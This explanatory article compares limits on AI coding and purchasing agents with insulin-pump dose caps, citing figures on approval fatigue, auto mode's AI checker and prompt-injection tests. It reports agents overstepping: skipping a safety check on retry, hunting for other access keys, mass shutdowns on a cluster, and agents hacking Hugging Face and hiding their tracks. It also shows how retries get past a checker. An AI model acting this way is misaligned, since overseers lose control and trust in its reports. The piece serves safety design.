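In a controlled test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may be more careful with their own files. But the decline within a session is what one would expect if people stop reading the requests.

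Many users also turn approval requests off. In an Anthropic study of how people use its agents, new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and that share rose to more than 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience, according to Blockchain News. Growing trust may explain only part of this increase. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints text from the study, notes that manual approval was the default, so some people may just have been changing the setting to match their preferences.

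The same experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking every step to letting the agent run for longer while they watch and step in. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the longest sessions without supervision exceeded forty minutes. Stepping in requires someone who is watching and can still undo the mistake, so it would not have helped the laboratory at three in the morning.

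Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without an approval request. Some of these rules allowed any command. Many more allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can run other commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all approval requests turned off.

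Insulin users also loosen limits that get in their way, but no one can count how many do. Anthropic collects usage data, so it could count how many of its own users loosened limits, and it used those figures to redesign the safeguard.

Some people decide how closely to supervise an agent based on who a mistake would hurt. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai uses automatic checking for all his own coding but returns to reviewing by hand when the agent's work affects other teams.

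### How well automatic checking works

The redesign, called auto mode, became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. A second AI model, instead of a person, reviews each risky action and allows or blocks it. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but Anthropic left out the agent's explanations so that the agent could not persuade the reviewing model to make a bad decision.

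The checker works in two stages. The first is quick and errs toward blocking, and the second examines anything the first flagged more carefully. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents and on 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
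| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

In 1,000 harmless actions, the first stage alone would interrupt the agent 85 times, and both stages together only 4 times. Users get fewer interruptions, but more dangers are missed. Developers face the same trade-off when they loosen a dose cap to leave room for meals. The 17% is uncertain because it comes from so few cases, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

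In the test with paid testers, the checker blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The tired testers stopped only 6 that the checker had allowed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%.

Results from real use are similar but harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and another AI model judged how serious the harm was.

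In a test by Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, attackers hid instructions in material that the agent would read, such as a web page. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Even without the checker, only about one attempt in 1,100 succeeded, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the checker directly with artificial attacks. The checker missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic had used some of the attacks to improve it.

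All these figures describe an AI model checking another AI model. Figures for simple fixed rules, such as a spending cap, are much harder to find. The two fail differently, because a checker that sometimes misses a danger gives an agent a reason to try again. If the checker misses 17% of dangerous actions and each attempt is independent, then:

chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through = 1 − 0.83ⁿ

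This comes to 43% for three attempts and 98% for twenty. The real chances are lower, since a checker that blocks a dangerous action once will probably block it again. Anthropic still limits the attempts. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and hands the decision to a person, or shuts down if no one is available.

The laboratory's $200 cap needs no such rule, because it blocks a $230 payment no matter how many times the agent tries. The agent could still split the purchase into two payments of $115, but these would count toward the $1,000.

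### A rule that the model must accept failure

An agent with a task to finish has an incentive to split the payment, whereas an insulin controller gives the capped dose and recalculates. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft opened for public comment on 14 September 2026, addresses this incentive by requiring a model to fail at its task if success would meaningfully violate the code, as Hennis (2026) explains in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the discussion had become urgent after about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. The agents sometimes tried to cover their tracks, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026).

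In the laboratory, an agent that followed the draft would not buy the $230 filter and would report that the limit had stopped it. The draft ranks its own rules above the policies of the business that deploys the model, and those policies above the user's preferences. The agent therefore couldn't ignore the laboratory's spending policy just because an employee was in a hurry.

Several other provisions resemble features of the insulin systems:

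- Work that the agent does alone has an agreed stopping point, after which it needs new permission to continue. A temporary basal rate also ends by itself unless the controller renews it.
- Text in files, web pages and messages from other AI systems carries no authority by default. If an invoice states that the spending limit is now $5,000, the agent should ignore it.
- The agent may not widen its own task. Any other agents it uses must work under rules at least as strict and must accept shutdown, according to Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*.

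The rule about other agents wouldn't solve the laboratory's problem with ten copies, which takes a shared count.

The draft describes how a model should behave, so it works only as well as the training based on it. Microsoft had not yet used it in training when it was published. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the company planned to revise the draft toward the end of 2026 and use the revised version to guide models from 2027. Hennis notes that Microsoft calls the draft a north star and not a guarantee of how models perform today. It also doesn't apply to other companies' models that Microsoft hosts.

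An external limit would still work better with a model that accepts failure. The prepaid card caps the loss at $1,000 with any model, but an agent that treats a refusal as final won't look for another way to pay.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The purchasing agent resembles an insulin controller because money, like insulin, is easy to count. Most agents can do more than pay.

| | Insulin controller | Purchasing agent | Agent with access to a company's computers |
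|---|---|---|---|
| What it can do | give or withhold insulin | place orders and pay | run commands, send messages, change files |
| Unit for a limit | units of insulin | dollars | none that covers everything |
| Remedy | sugar, within minutes | returns, if the shop accepts them | backups for deleted files, nothing for leaked data |
| Who is harmed | the person wearing the pump | mainly the laboratory | the company, its customers, strangers |
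| Can it look for gaps in a limit? | no | yes | yes |

A limit on quantity is useful because it puts a ceiling on harm:

largest harm = amount the limit allows × worst harm per unit

For insulin, the harm per unit is the insulin sensitivity factor. For the laboratory, each dollar spent does at most a dollar of harm, provided that the purchases themselves are harmless. But no one can say how much harm a single email could do at worst. Ten emails may all be polite questions about delivery dates, or one of them may contain the medical records of every patient in a study, and a limit of ten emails a day wouldn't stop that one. Even a small payment can have effects beyond its price, for example if $20 buys the first month of a five-year contract.

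The owner's consent also counts for less with AI agents. Adults who raise max IOB mostly risk their own health, but an employee who raises an agent's limit risks the employer's money and possibly customers' data. The person who runs an agent therefore shouldn't always be the one who sets its limits. In companies that use Claude Code, an administrator can already separate these roles by fixing the default mode for everyone or turning auto mode off. A weaker form of the same problem arises when a parent sets a child's insulin limits.

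Agents also react to limits in ways that an insulin controller cannot. Anthropic describes several cases adapted from its internal records. One agent tried to release software, failed a safety check, and tried again with an option that skipped the check. Another ran into a login error and, without asking, began searching the computer for other access keys, which might have been meant for a different task. Both agents were only trying to finish the job, and Anthropic reports that it doesn't currently see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. But the company's default rules also block an agent from changing its own permission settings, a restriction no one has needed for an insulin controller.

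AI agents are easier to limit than insulin controllers in one way, because they can often stop safely. An insulin controller can't safely stop all insulin, so its developers had to choose a fallback that keeps some flowing. A purchasing agent can usually stop with no worse result than a late delivery. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

### For and against fixed limits

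The best reason to use fixed limits anyway is that they work even when no one knows why an agent is misbehaving. The laboratory loses no more than $1,000 whether the cause is a website that never confirms an order, a fake invoice, a misunderstanding or an agent with a bad goal. A person approving purchases might tire after fifty requests or be persuaded by a more capable agent, but the limit stays the same. A reviewer can also check the limit in minutes, which isn't possible for the model as a whole.

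This applies to more than money. In another incident Anthropic described, an agent tried to shut down programs across roughly two thousand parts of a computing cluster, and queued deletions that would have disrupted training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode detected the danger and stopped it. A rule that no agent may shut down more than 20 programs without a person's approval would also have stopped it, even if the danger had gone undetected. Developers can set similar limits on how many files an agent deletes, how many people it contacts or how many copies of itself it starts.

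The main reason not to rely on these limits is that they restrict only the actions they list. An insulin pump delivers insulin through one tube, so a limit there covers everything the controller can do. An agent with a company's email account and a web browser can act in many ways, and its developers won't think of them all. If it can't pay by card, it may ask the supplier for credit. A more capable agent can find more of these routes, so a list that is adequate for one model may not be adequate for the next.

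Limits that are too tight can also lead people to work around them, as they can on hospital pumps. The payroll company Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted auto mode because constant permission requests were pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks entirely.

Fixed limits should therefore be the main safeguard where the count measures the harm well, as with the laboratory's money. When a single action can do great harm, such as publishing data or wiping backups, counting doesn't help, and it is better not to give the agent that ability. If the agent needs it, a person should approve each use. These requests have to be rare, because the people who approved 97% of routine prompts still rejected more than a third of plans.
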